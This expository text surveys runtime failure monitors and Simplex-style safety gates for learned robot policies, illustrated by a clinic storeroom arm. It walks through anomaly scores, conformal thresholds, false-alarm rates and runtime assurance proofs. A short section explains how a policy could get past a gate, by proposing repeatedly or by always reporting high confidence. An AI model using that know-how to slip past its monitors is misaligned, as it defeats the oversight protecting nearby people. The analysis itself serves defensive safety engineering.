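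A disconnected robot could not use this version because the model, GPT-4o, ran in the cloud. It also took 14 seconds on average to answer. A model can run locally, but it needs powerful hardware. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) ran an open model with eight billion parameters on an A6000 GPU. Each judgement took 2.3 seconds, and the balanced accuracy was 71%. At the usual 16-bit precision, the parameters alone would fill about 16 gigabytes, twice the memory of the small Jetson board.

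Such judges can also be bad at spotting a wrong destination, which is surprising because they read the instruction. In Zhou and colleagues' simulated tests, GPT-5 had an AUROC of 0.91 for the gripper that stayed open, but only 0.49 for the book on its way to the wrong compartment. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may do better.

*Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) measures progress with a tiny fraction of the computation. It uses a *linear probe*, which is a weighted sum of activations the policy already computes. The probe is trained on successful episodes to estimate the share of the task's time that remains, which falls from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. The score is the estimated share minus the expected share. If fetches take 40 seconds on average, the expected share after 30 seconds is 0.25. If the probe estimates 0.6 at that point, the score is 0.35,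 which means the arm has fallen behind.

The probe takes 0.026 milliseconds per step on an A6000, so even a small board should be able to run it. It would probably miss an arm that delivers the wrong box on time. On a real task in which the arm poured coffee beans and could spill them, its AUROC was 0.26, worse than guessing, perhaps because a few spilled beans barely change the image. A version trained on other tasks scored 0.84 on the pouring task. Neither figure is very reliable, because there were only twenty attempts at each task.

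### Learning from recorded failures

Unlike the scores described so far, SAFE, which Gu, Ju and colleagues introduced in 2025, needs recorded failures. According to *SAFECAST*, engineers run the policy many times and label each episode a success or a failure. They then train a small neural network to predict that label from the policy's activations at every step. The network's output is the score, and producing it adds very little computation.

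The labels are crude because they apply to whole episodes. If the arm carries a vial perfectly for twenty seconds and then drops it, those twenty seconds also count as a failure. Park and colleagues use a different training rule, which requires only that the highest score in a failing episode exceed the highest score in a successful one by a set margin. A second rule raises the average score after the point where it rises most sharply. On simulated tasks from the standard LIBERO-10 set, using the OpenVLA policy, their method reached a balanced accuracy of 85%, compared with 82% for the better version of SAFE.

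A score trained on failures can also miss kinds of failure that it has not seen. *SAFECAST* tests SAFE with extra objects, different lighting, new starting positions and reworded instructions. The tests use the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, averaged over nine threshold settings. On a real arm running the policy π0, SAFE scored 0.41. A monitor that always predicted failure would have scored 0.73, because more than half of the episodes failed. This gap reflects the limits of F1 as much as those of SAFE, since a constant alarm is useless, but 0.41 is still a poor result.

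As a remedy, *SAFECAST* deliberately changes the conditions before deployment. Researchers add distracting objects or reword the request, run the policy again, and use the new episodes both for training and for setting the threshold. On the π0 arm, this raised F1 from 0.41 to 0.54, still below the score for always raising an alarm. With another policy, π0-FAST, F1 rose from 0.75 to 0.81, above the 0.77 for always raising an alarm. The improvement depends on choosing changes that resemble those the robot will meet.

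In the π0 experiment, researchers trained the probe on 27 ordinary failures before adding any from changed conditions. The storeroom arm would take about ten months to produce that many. Simulation may produce failures faster. In one *SAFECAST* experiment, a probe trained entirely in simulation, with its threshold set using real episodes, did better than one trained only on the smaller set of real data.

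### Which scores do best on the same test

Most of the results above come from different robots, tasks and measures, so they cannot be used to rank the monitors. Bhardwaj and colleagues compared monitors directly by running π0.5 on six simulated tasks and keeping 600 attempts, half of them failures. The table gives the AUROC for whole episodes. For the last column, they trained each monitor on three tasks and tested it on the other three, then averaged the results over all twenty ways of splitting the six tasks.

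| Score | Needs recorded failures | Same tasks as in training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, judging one step at a time | Yes | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| SAFE, with memory of earlier steps | Yes | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Progress probe | No | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| FAIL-Detect, density of activations | No | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| FIPER, novelty only | No | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| FIPER, entropy only | No | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Sentinel, plan disagreement only | No | 0.48 | 0.48 |

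Recorded failures helped only slightly here. The progress probe came close to SAFE without them, although the researchers were testing their own method. The density and novelty scores were much less accurate on new tasks, probably because any new task looks unfamiliar. Plan disagreement did no better than guessing, although it worked well on the smaller policies that Agia and colleagues tested.

Park and colleagues also tested many of these scores, measuring balanced accuracy after setting a threshold. On LIBERO-10 with OpenVLA, accuracy fell from 67% on familiar tasks to 51% on new ones for the Mahalanobis distance, and from 82% to 78% for the better version of SAFE. With π0.5 on tasks from VLABench, which Bhardwaj and colleagues also used, accuracy fell from 79% to 64% for SAFE but rose from 62% to 67% for FAIL-Detect.

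The two studies therefore disagree about which scores cope with new tasks. Part of the difference may come from the measures, because balanced accuracy depends on the threshold, unlike AUROC. Park and colleagues also gave the distance and density methods some failure data, which they do not normally use. A maker would have to repeat the comparison on its own robot before relying on either ranking.

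### From a score to an alarm

*Split conformal calibration* sets a threshold from recorded successes and limits the rate of false alarms. "Split" means that the calibration episodes are separate from those used to train the score. The method does not assume the scores follow a bell curve or any other particular distribution.

The maker records the highest score from each of n successful episodes, because a single score above the threshold is enough to raise an alarm, and sorts these n numbers from lowest to highest. If the arm then completes another successful episode under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking.

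Suppose the threshold is the k-th lowest calibration score. The new episode raises a false alarm only if it lands in one of the n + 1 − k places above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is

(n + 1 − k) / (n + 1)

If the alarm threshold is the kth lowest score from n successful episodes, keeping the chance of a false alarm on a new successful episode at or below a target α requires k to be at least (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number. With nine episodes and a target of 10%, k = 10 × 0.9 = 9, so the threshold is the highest of the nine scores. With eight episodes, 9 × 0.9 = 8.1, which rounds up to 9, but there are only eight scores. A 10% target therefore requires at least nine successful episodes. In general, n must be at least 1/α − 1, so a 5% target requires 19 episodes and a 1% target requires 99.

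Published experiments do not always use enough calibration episodes to guarantee their target false-alarm rate. For the chair-pushing robot, Agia and colleagues aimed for 5% false alarms with ten calibration episodes, but the lowest rate that ten episodes can guarantee is 1/11, or about 9%.

With only nine calibration episodes, a particular robot's false-alarm rate can also be well above 10%, because that figure is an average over all the sets of nine that the maker might have recorded. There is some score that 20% of good episodes exceed, and the chance that all nine calibration episodes fall below it is 0.8⁹, or about 13%. The threshold is then below that score too, so the true false-alarm rate is above 20%. With 99 episodes and the same 10% target, the chance of a rate above 20% is less than 1%.

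Many scores rise and fall during a normal episode, so a fixed threshold can be too strict at one moment and too lax at another. Xu and colleagues use a threshold that follows the average score through the episode, with a margin set so that the false-alarm limit applies to the whole episode. A simpler approach sets a separate threshold for each moment, with a 10% chance of a false alarm at each, but these chances accumulate. Over twenty independent moments, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Real scores change gradually, so neighbouring moments are not independent and the total is usually lower. FIPER's 35% false-alarm rate came from per-moment thresholds like these.

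If two monitors each have a 5% limit on their false-alarm rate and either can raise the alarm, the combined rate can reach 10%. It stays at or below 5% when both must agree, as in FIPER.

### When new episodes stop resembling the old ones

The guarantee depends on new episodes coming from the same conditions as the calibration episodes. Xu and colleagues calibrated monitors on a real two-armed robot that folded a neatly placed red towel, then changed the starting conditions by crumpling the towel and placing a blue spatula beside it. The robot sometimes still succeeded, but some of the monitors raised an alarm in every episode. Its successful attempts had become slower and jerkier, so the researchers suggest that some of them should perhaps count as failures.

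Recalibrating with successful runs from the new conditions helped, but someone had to collect and label those runs. Worn pads cause the same problem in the storeroom. To deal with it, some monitors adjust their thresholds after deployment.

Even when conditions don't change, the calibration limits only false alarms. The same ranking argument can limit missed failures if it is applied to recorded failures instead of successes. A 10% limit on misses would require at least nine recorded failures, and these would have to resemble future failures, which is hard to ensure because failures take so many forms.

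### Why most alarms can be false

A monitor with good error rates can still produce mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Suppose a robot arm makes 1,000 fetches and 2% of them fail. If the monitor catches 90% of failures and raises a false alarm in 10% of successes, it raises 18 correct alarms and 98 false ones.

| | Failed fetches | Successful fetches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 18 | 98 | 116 |
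| No alarm | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 116 alarms are genuine, or about 16%. At ten fetches a day, the nurse would get slightly more than one alarm a day and find a real problem about once every six alarms. In general, if a share p of episodes fail, the share of alarms that are genuine is

(p × share of failures caught) / (p × share of failures caught + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate)

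As the policy improves, a smaller share of alarms is genuine. If the arm failed in 0.9% of fetches, as Sunday's laundry robot did, about one alarm in thirteen would be genuine. With FIPER's 92% detection rate and 35% false-alarm rate, about one alarm in twenty would be genuine at a 2% failure rate.

If 2% of episodes fail, the monitor can raise only 18 false alarms in 980 successes, a rate of about 1.8%, for half of its alarms to be genuine. Calibrating to that target takes at least 54 successful episodes, which the arm could record in under a week. But a higher threshold also misses more failures.

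This problem tends not to show up in laboratory tests, because researchers usually include many failures so that they have enough to study. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' simulated test, half of the episodes failed. If a monitor caught 90% of failures and had a 10% false-alarm rate, 90% of its alarms would be correct with that mix, compared with 16% in the clinic.

### Early, and early enough

An alarm is early if it comes before the episode ends, but it can prevent harm only if the robot still has time to react. Suppose a vial starts to slip and leaves the fingers 0.8 seconds later. The monitor computes a new score every 0.5 seconds, each score takes 0.1 seconds to compute, and the arm needs another 0.3 seconds to respond. In the worst case, the arm responds 0.9 seconds after the slip starts, which is too late to stop the vial from falling.

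Most published detection times measure only how early in the episode the alarm came. In failing episodes, FIPER raised its alarm on average 30% of the way through the maximum time allowed. This does not show whether the robot had already dropped something. Seligmann and colleagues chose not to mark a moment of failure in their recordings, partly because a policy may fail at one step, try again and succeed.

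The total share of failures caught also doesn't show how early a monitor catches them. Bhardwaj and colleagues set the false-alarm rate at 5% and counted the failures each monitor had caught by halfway through the episode and by the end. The version of SAFE that scores one step at a time had caught 8% of failures by halfway and 77% by the end. The version with memory had caught 37% by halfway and 72% by the end. For a robot that handles glass, the version with memory may be the better choice even though it catches slightly fewer failures overall.

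Some delay comes from the score itself. When disagreement rises suddenly and stays high, VLA-FAIL's smoothed score needs seven new plans to reflect half of the rise, which takes 3.5 seconds if the arm plans twice a second. Other scores react quickly, but only once the failure has begun. In one of Xu and colleagues' simulated tests, the score jumped when a part slipped from the gripper. An alarm at that point is early enough for the robot to pick the part up again, but too late to save a glass vial. Agia and colleagues state that Sentinel detects failures as they happen and does not aim to predict them.

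To check whether alarms come early enough, a maker has to mark the moment of harm in each recorded failure and measure how long before that moment the alarm came. For a dropped vial, that moment is when it leaves the robot's fingers.

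## What a monitor can do: warn, block or take over

When a monitor detects a problem, it can warn a person, refuse the policy's next action, or take control away from the policy altogether.

A false warning does little harm. If the storeroom arm sounds a buzzer by mistake and keeps working, the nurse looks up and sees that nothing has happened. But a warning only helps if she is in the room, and even then she is unlikely to catch a vial that leaves the gripper 0.8 seconds after it starts to slip.

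A monitor that blocks movements does not depend on a person responding to a warning. Blocking the next movement is enough if the robot's arm is standing still, but if the arm is already swinging towards a shelf, a fallback controller has to take over and slow it down.

False alarms do more harm when a monitor has more power. The monitor in the earlier example raised 98 false alarms in 1,000 fetches. If these were only warnings, someone would glance at the robot 98 times unnecessarily. If each one stopped the arm, the clinic would lose nearly a tenth of its deliveries. It therefore makes sense to use a learned anomaly score for warnings and to reserve takeovers for limits that engineers can check.

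### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design for taking over is the *Simplex architecture*, which was originally meant to let engineers replace control software while a plant was running. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes factories that kept outdated software because a faulty upgrade could halt production. Running three copies and taking a majority vote does not solve this problem. If engineers upgrade one copy, the other two outvote it, however good it is. If they upgrade two, a bug in the new version makes the system fail.

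Simplex instead switches to a trusted controller when the new one misbehaves. In one demonstration, a personal computer balanced an upright pendulum while audience members rewrote the control software and added any bugs they liked. According to Sha and colleagues, the changes could improve the control but not worsen it.

Sha set out the general idea in 2001 in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. As Crenshaw (2008) summarises it, the design switches between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one. For a robot, the high-performance controller is the unverified policy and the high-assurance controller is the fallback. The switching rule has to hand control to the fallback while it can still recover.

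In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the principle with two sorting programs, a fast one that is too complicated to verify and a slow one that is proven correct. A safeguard stops the fast program from adding, deleting or changing items in the list. A separate, small checker accepts the fast program's answer only if it arrives on time and is in order. Otherwise, the slow program sorts the list, so the final answer is correct whatever the fast program does.

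Movements are harder to check than sorted lists, because there is often no way to tell whether a command is correct. Sha's solution is to reject any command that might put the robot in a state the fallback couldn't handle, and to allow all others, even though some may be wrong. The Boeing 777 works on a similar principle. Its normal flight controller is new and complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

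The guarantee depends on the switch and the fallback working when the policy fails. Sha says engineers must verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt or delay the switch or fallback. This is difficult on a small board where the policy and the monitor share memory and a processor. Some larger computers separate the policy and monitor in hardware. NVIDIA's IGX Thor, for example, has a safety processor that is physically isolated from the main computer and has its own power, clocks and connections.

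### The rule for the storeroom arm

Suppose the arm's fallback is to brake, and the safety rule is that a moving gripper must stay at least 30 centimetres from any person. The gate needs to know how far the arm and the nurse could each travel before the arm stops. If the arm is moving straight towards her, the gap it needs is

gap = vt + v²/(2b) + w(t + v/b) + 0.3

Here v is the arm's speed, t is the delay before the brakes act (including the wait until the next check), b is the braking rate and w is the nurse's walking speed. The first two terms give the arm's stopping distance, and the third gives the distance the nurse walks in the same time. Suppose t is 0.1 seconds, b is 2 metres per second squared and w is 1.6 metres per second.

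| Arm's speed | Arm travels | Nurse travels | Margin | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 11 cm | 56 cm | 30 cm | 97 cm |
| 0.3 m/s | 5 cm | 40 cm | 30 cm | 75 cm |
| 0.1 m/s | 1 cm | 24 cm | 30 cm | 55 cm |

If the nurse is 80 centimetres away, the gate blocks an arm movement at 0.5 metres per second but allows one at 0.3. A monitor that acted only when she was 30 centimetres away would be too late, because at the higher speed the gap could shrink by another 67 centimetres before the arm stopped.

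The calculation protects her only if its assumptions hold. They could fail if, for example, she runs or the brakes weaken. The rule also cannot stop her from walking into a stationary arm.

The gate can also adjust the policy's action instead of stopping the arm completely. A *safety filter* replaces a refused action with the nearest permitted one, which here means slowing the arm to about 0.34 metres per second. A *blending* design mixes the policy's commands with the fallback's, giving the fallback more weight as danger approaches. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, point out drawbacks of both. Near a limit, a filter can switch rapidly on and off, which makes the movement jerky and wears out the motors. In a blend, the two commands can cancel each other out. If the policy steers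 left of a bottle and the fallback steers right, an equal mix may send the arm straight into it.

### A test on a real robot

Jäger and colleagues tested a Simplex design on a wheeled robot built for city streets. The robot had to stay within 1 metre of its planned path. The fallback was a simple path-following controller. Before the tests, the researchers calculated the positions and headings from which the fallback could return the robot to the path without going more than 1 metre off it. The calculation took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each version of the fallback.

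Every 0.05 seconds during a drive, the switching rule predicted where the main controller's command would take the robot. If the prediction fell outside the recoverable region, the fallback took over. At first, the rule predicted only one 0.05-second step ahead. This was enough in a simulation that used the same simplified equations as the calculation. The researchers reversed the steering for three seconds in each of 4,000 runs, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres.

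Predicting one step ahead was far too little on the real robot. The researchers drove it in circles at about 1 metre per second, injected faults at random moments and tried longer predictions.

| Prediction | Largest distance from the path |
|---|---|
| 1 step (0.05 s) | 11.4 m |
| 5 steps (0.25 s) | 2.3 m |
| 10 steps (0.5 s) | 1.1 m |
| 15 steps (0.75 s) | 0.68 m |

The robot broke the limit in 3 of 129 interventions with ten steps and in none of 70 with fifteen. This is encouraging, but 70 successes in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of about 4%.

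The original calculation was correct for its equations, but they left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays. Jäger and colleagues found the extra margin by trial, so the proof does not cover it. The 0.1-second delay in the storeroom example is the same kind of assumption, and the maker would have to test it on the real arm.

The researchers also gave control to a policy that had learned from recordings of a person driving the robot. With a 12-step prediction, the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path on three runs through a city course. The fallback took over about once per run, for roughly a second at most. Each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.1 at worst, although this was on a desktop-class processor. A switching rule can need much less computing power than most of the anomaly scores because the hard calculations happen before deployment.

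### When stopping is dangerous

For most factory machines, the safest response to trouble is to cut the power. A walking robot falls over if it loses power, and some humanoids weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms), according to Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*. ISO, the international standards body, is drafting safety requirements for robots that need active control to stay balanced.

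In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) describe a work area they set up at Siemens for a small humanoid robot. A light curtain detects anyone who steps in, and a safety controller sends the stop command. Existing standards gave them a way to rate the reliability of everything up to that command. They had no such method for the robot's response, because it needs the same balancing software to stand still as to walk.

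A humanoid needs a fallback that actively brings it to a stable stance, but this does not work from every position. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) train a monitor to estimate the chance that the fallback will succeed from the robot's current state. They take states from recordings of a real robot, run the fallback from each one in simulation, and label each result a success or failure. Most states are easy to classify, so they run later simulations mainly on states where the monitor makes the largest errors. The monitor triggers the fallback when the estimated chance of success drops below a chosen threshold, before stopping becomes impossible.

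Sometimes a robot can no longer stop upright, for instance during a fast run. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) describes a system that then switches to a controlled fall. In simulation, the robot stopped successfully from 96.4% of nearly 180,000 starting states that differed from its training data. It failed in roughly one case in 28, which would be a poor record for an emergency stop next to people.

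Cutting power to the storeroom arm will not make it fall over, but it will release the vial if the gripper needs power to stay closed. The arm should therefore stop moving and keep its grip, but let go if it has closed on the nurse's finger. Braking hard can also be risky, because it may make a heavy bottle slip through worn gripper pads. A fallback that was safe with new pads can become unsafe as they wear, even if its software stays the same.

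People need to decide how a robot should handle these cases before anything goes wrong. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, argues that automation teams must define approved exit states for robots that lose permission to act. In the storeroom, the maker would have to list the situations in which the arm might stop, choose a response for each and test it. The gate would also have to detect which of these situations had occurred.

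### A guarantee that holds for any policy

The basic Simplex guarantee assumes that the gate knows the exact state of the robot and its surroundings, but a gate that relies on cameras can only estimate that state. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proves a guarantee that allows for this uncertainty and holds regardless of which policy is running.

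Their proof has three conditions. The policy must be able to reach the motors only through the gate. At every step, the gate must work out a set of permitted actions, carry out the policy's proposed action if it is in the set, and otherwise switch to the fallback. Finally, engineers must have shown before deployment that the robot will obey its safety rule, apart from a small residual risk, as long as the gate permits only safe actions. A safe action here is one that obeys the rule and leaves the fallback able to take over.

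Under these conditions, the chance that the robot ever breaks the rule is no more than the gate's risks at each step, added together, plus the residual risk from the design. In symbols, over T steps,

P(violation) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T + η

Here α₁ is the highest chance that the set at step 1 contains an unsafe action, and so on for later steps, and η is the residual risk. If the robot breaks the rule, then either the engineers' safety argument failed or the gate's set contained an unsafe action at some step. The chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is never more than the sum of their separate chances. Nothing in the formula depends on the policy, so the limit stays the same if someone retrains the policy, replaces it halfway through a task or sabotages it.

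The sum can grow quickly. At 25 checks a second, a 40-second fetch involves 1,000 checks. If the gate's risk is one in a million at each check and η is 0.0001, the limit is 0.0011 per fetch, or about one violation in 900 fetches. If the gate's risk is 0.1% at each check, the sum reaches 1 and the limit no longer guarantees anything.

Wan and colleagues also give a version that doesn't add a risk for every check. Suppose the cameras place the nurse inside a region, and the chance that she is ever outside it during the fetch is at most Γ. The gate uses a calculation with no random element to permit only movements that would be safe wherever she is in that region. The limit is then Γ + η, however many checks there are.

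The region is correct only if the ranges for all the quantities are correct at once, though. Suppose the gate tracks 13 quantities and gives each a range that is correct 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, all 13 ranges are correct together only about 51% of the time.

### Why a policy should not get repeated tries

It might seem simpler to test each proposal as it arrives. Suppose the gate wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe proposals, and the policy makes a new proposal whenever the gate refuses one. If every proposal is unsafe and the tests are independent, the chance that the gate accepts at least one of k proposals is

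1 − 0.95ᵏ

If a gate wrongly passes 5% of unsafe plans, and its errors are independent, the chance that it passes at least one is 40% after 10 unsafe plans and 92% after 50. This can happen even if the policy isn't optimized to get past the gate, because many systems generate several plans and use the first one that passes.

Real tests are rarely independent. With a 5% error rate per test, the chance of at least one mistake stays at 5% if the gate makes the same mistake about every proposal. In the worst case, the mistakes never overlap and the chance reaches 100% after 20 tries. A maker that knows the maximum number of tries can lower the error rate to match. For example, a rate of 0.5% per test keeps the total chance at or below 5% over ten tries. With unlimited tries, no fixed error rate above zero guarantees that limit.

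Certifying a whole set of actions avoids the problem because the set does not change when the policy tries again, and α already bounds the chance that it contains an unsafe action. Wan and colleagues prove that certifying a set is also the only way to limit, for every possible policy, the chance of carrying out an unsafe proposal. However, an action outside the set is not necessarily harmful, so a robot can be safe without such a guarantee.

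An anomaly monitor that scores sampled plans one at a time fails this standard, even if each score is fairly accurate. A gate that skips its check when the policy outputs high confidence also fails, because a policy that always outputs high confidence would then control the motors directly.

### Which part may learn

A gate like this lets the policy learn without restriction. The storeroom policy could adjust its grip every night without the clinic needing a new safety argument. If the policy learned badly, it would propose more actions outside the permitted set, so the arm would stop more often and deliver less, but the limit on violations would not change. That limit covers only the rule the gate enforces, so if the rule covers only distance from people, the policy could still learn to crush cartons.

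The proof can cover a gate that learns, but only if its risk limits hold for every history that any policy could produce. This is because the policy's behaviour determines much of what the gate learns from.

For example, if the arm's brakes weaken from 2 to 1 metre per second squared, the gap it needs at 0.5 metres per second grows from 97 centimetres to about 1.4 metres. A gate using the old braking figure would permit dangerous movements, so it makes sense for the gate to measure the brakes and update the figure. But if the policy has moved the arm slowly for months, the gate has measured only gentle stops and could overestimate the braking at full speed. To keep the guarantee, the gate would have to allow for this, perhaps by assuming weak brakes at any speed it has not tested recently.

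Many common methods do not meet this condition. Wan and colleagues note that a limit calibrated on one system's behaviour does not automatically hold for other systems. This applies to the thresholds in the previous section that come from recorded successes. The adaptive allowance that Lin and colleagues use holds for any sequence of data, but only as an average over a long run, and the proof requires a limit on each step or on the whole task. Some methods do meet the condition, such as a position estimate from a sensor with a known maximum error. Without such a limit, a gate that updates itself may gradually widen what it permits, as a later section explains.

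### What the sensors cannot tell apart

No gate can be both safe and useful if its sensors cannot separate a harmless situation from a dangerous one. Suppose the arm is about to push a box to the back of a shelf. Usually the space behind the box is empty, but occasionally the nurse has her hand there, and the camera sees almost the same picture in both cases. Wan and colleagues prove that

α + β + δ ≥ 1

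Here α is the gate's error, the chance that it permits an unsafe action when the hand is there, and β is its lost usefulness, the chance that it refuses the push when the space is empty. The term δ measures how well the gate's data distinguish the two situations, from 0 if they look identical to 1 if they never look alike.

If δ is 0.2 and both situations are equally common, even the best possible guesser will be right only 60% of the time. If the maker wants the gate to refuse no more than 5% of harmless pushes, α must be at least 1 − 0.05 − 0.2 = 0.75, so the gate will be wrong at least 75% of the time when the nurse's hand is there. If the maker limits that error to 1%, the gate must refuse at least 79% of harmless pushes.

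The proof relies on the fact that the gate has only its data to go on, so changing the situation can change its chance of permitting the push by at most δ. A sensor at the back of the shelf would help, but a better algorithm or more footage from a camera that cannot see behind the box would not. If the sensor raised δ to 0.98, the gate could keep its error at 1% and the inequality would require it to refuse only 1% of harmless pushes.

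The maker can also avoid the choice by closing off the back of the shelf so that no hand can reach in, or by making the arm push so gently that the movement is harmless either way. If neither is possible, the gate can switch to its fallback whenever its result is uncertain.

### Errors of meaning

Limits on distance, speed and force don't stop a robot arm from delivering the wrong medicine, such as potassium chloride instead of saline, because the arm can do so while staying within all three limits. The same movement can also be safe or harmful depending on what is nearby. GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* gives the example of pouring hot water, which is fine into a mug but not onto someone's hand.

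This is a serious objection to relying on a gate alone. Mathematically, the safety rule can be any condition on the state of the world, including that the box in the tray is the one the nurse asked for, but the gate has to be able to check it. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, also recommend a Simplex design for robots that run large learned models. They note that safety requirements concern objects and the relations between them, and that the link between sensor data and such concepts is often incomplete in open environments. Two boxes from the same manufacturer may differ only in a line of small print, so δ for an ordinary camera could be low.

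Simple checks can catch some errors of meaning. A barcode reader on the gripper could compare the box with the order and reject any mismatch, a limit as firm as one on speed. This check would not help if the nurse had ordered the wrong drug, or if she had typed "the usual fluids" and the policy had inferred which ones she meant.

Sha gives a medical example of the same difficulty, a pump that lets patients give themselves painkillers after surgery. Nobody can verify the patient's judgement, so the pump has to be safe however often the patient presses the button. A maximum dose can achieve that because a doctor can specify it as a number, but much of what makes a storeroom delivery right or wrong can't be specified that way. To catch errors that a numerical limit would miss, the clinic has to rely on a learned monitor that can prompt the nurse to check the label. The monitor's reference goes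 out of date as the clinic's stock and requests change.

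## Letting the monitor learn on the robot

A frozen monitor can lose most of its usefulness when a robot's task changes. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) trained failure monitors on one task and tested them on recordings of another. The average AUROC across four policies fell from 0.62 on the original task to 0.54 on the new one, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

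This was a severe test because each task had its own version of the policy, so after the switch the monitor's inputs came from a network it had never been trained on. Worn gripper pads would probably reduce the monitor's performance less. With π0, one of the four policies, the monitor's score stayed at 0.58 after the switch, but only because the monitor was poor to begin with.

A fixed threshold can fail even more badly. In *AdaptNC*, Tumu, Singh and Mangharam (2026) forecast the paths of eight simulated agents moving through a shared space, and drew regions meant to contain the true path 90% of the time. The agents gradually began to react to others farther away. With a fixed threshold, the regions contained the true path only 3% of the time.

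Makers can't easily prevent this by collecting more data first. *Continuous Test-time Domain Adaptation for Efficient Fault Detection under Evolving Operating Conditions* (2025) points out that industrial systems often run under conditions too varied for anyone to gather a full set of training data, especially early in their service.

### What an update can change

An update on the robot can change four things:

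- The *threshold* can move while the score stays the same.
- The *readout*, the last layer of the monitor's network, can get new weights. It multiplies each feature that the earlier layers compute by a weight and adds up the results to give the score.
- The *whole network* can change, including the layers that compute the features.
- A *reset* can discard what the monitor has learned and fit it again on recent data.

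Moving the threshold is the simplest option, but it cannot repair a score that ranks failures wrongly. Suppose the storeroom monitor measures how far the item slips and how much it wobbles during each fetch, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The maker's score uses only slip, which worked well with new pads. With worn pads, every item slips, and wobble has become the better sign that an item will fall.

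| Fetch | Slip | Wobble | Maker's score (slip only) | Reweighted score (half of each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saline, delivered | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.45 |
| Gauze, delivered | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.40 |
| Vial, dropped | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.80 |
| Ampoule, dropped | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.65 |

The maker's score ranks a dropped item above a delivery in only one of the four possible pairs, an AUROC of 0.25. A threshold low enough to catch both dropped items also raises an alarm on both deliveries. No other threshold does better, because moving the threshold doesn't change the order of the scores. The reweighted score ranks both dropped items above both deliveries, and a threshold of 0.5 separates the two groups.

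### Adaptive conformal inference

A moving threshold is still useful, because even a score that ranks anomalies well can produce too many alarms after a change. Most methods for moving the threshold build on a rule from *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021). The allowance in Lin and colleagues' driving monitor follows the same rule.

Split conformal calibration sets the threshold at a level that, say, 10% of the recorded successes exceed. Adaptive conformal inference lets that percentage vary. Call it the working rate w, and call the target false-alarm rate α. After each successful episode,

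w(next) = w(now) + γ × (α − e)

Here e is 1 if the monitor raised a false alarm and 0 if it stayed quiet, and γ is the step size.

With α = 0.1, γ = 0.05 and the rate w starting at 0.1, a false alarm on the first success lowers w to 0.1 + 0.05 × (0.1 − 1) = 0.055, and the threshold rises to a level that only 5.5% of the recorded successes exceed. Two quiet successes, which set off no alarm, raise w to 0.060 and then 0.065, and another false alarm lowers it to 0.020. Each false alarm subtracts 0.045 and each quiet success adds 0.005, so nine quiet successes cancel one false alarm. The rate therefore holds steady only when one success in ten sets off an alarm, which is the target.

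The long-run bound follows from the fact that w cannot go far below zero. Once it is negative, the threshold is infinite, no alarm is possible and w has to rise again. So w never falls below −γ. After T successes, F of them with false alarms, adding up all the steps gives

w(final) = w(first) + γ × (αT − F)

Since w(final) is at least −γ, rearranging gives

F/T ≤ α + (w(first) + γ) / (γT)

With the numbers above, the false-alarm rate is at most 0.1 + 3/T, or 13% after 100 successes and 10.3% after 1,000. With the smaller step of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used, the 3/T term becomes 21/T, the same as in Lin and colleagues' guarantee. Smaller steps make the threshold steadier but slower to respond.

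The bound holds however the pads wear or the lighting changes, because the argument doesn't depend on where the scores come from. Gibbs and Candès tested the rule on forecasts of how much share prices would swing. During the 2008 financial crisis, ranges with a fixed setting failed for the mortgage company Fannie Mae, while the adaptive ones stayed close to their target.

### What the bound leaves out

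Like Lin and colleagues' guarantee, the bound applies only to a long-run average. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this kind of guarantee as weaker than the usual one.

In *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) prove that a closely related rule, which adjusts the threshold itself instead of the working rate, has a flaw when its step size is constant. Even if conditions never change, the threshold will sometimes be too high for any success to set off an alarm, and at other times so low that every success does. With a small step these lapses may be very rare, but they keep recurring. If the steps shrink over time, the threshold settles at the right value in stable conditions. But a robot whose pads keep wearing would then adjust more and more slowly, so Angelopoulos and colleagues also allow the step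 to grow again when a change seems likely.

For a clinic, the bigger gap is that the bound does not limit missed failures. F counts only alarms on successful episodes, and the proof holds even if the score is a random number. A monitor that raised alarms in a random 10% of episodes would meet the target exactly and miss 90% of failures.

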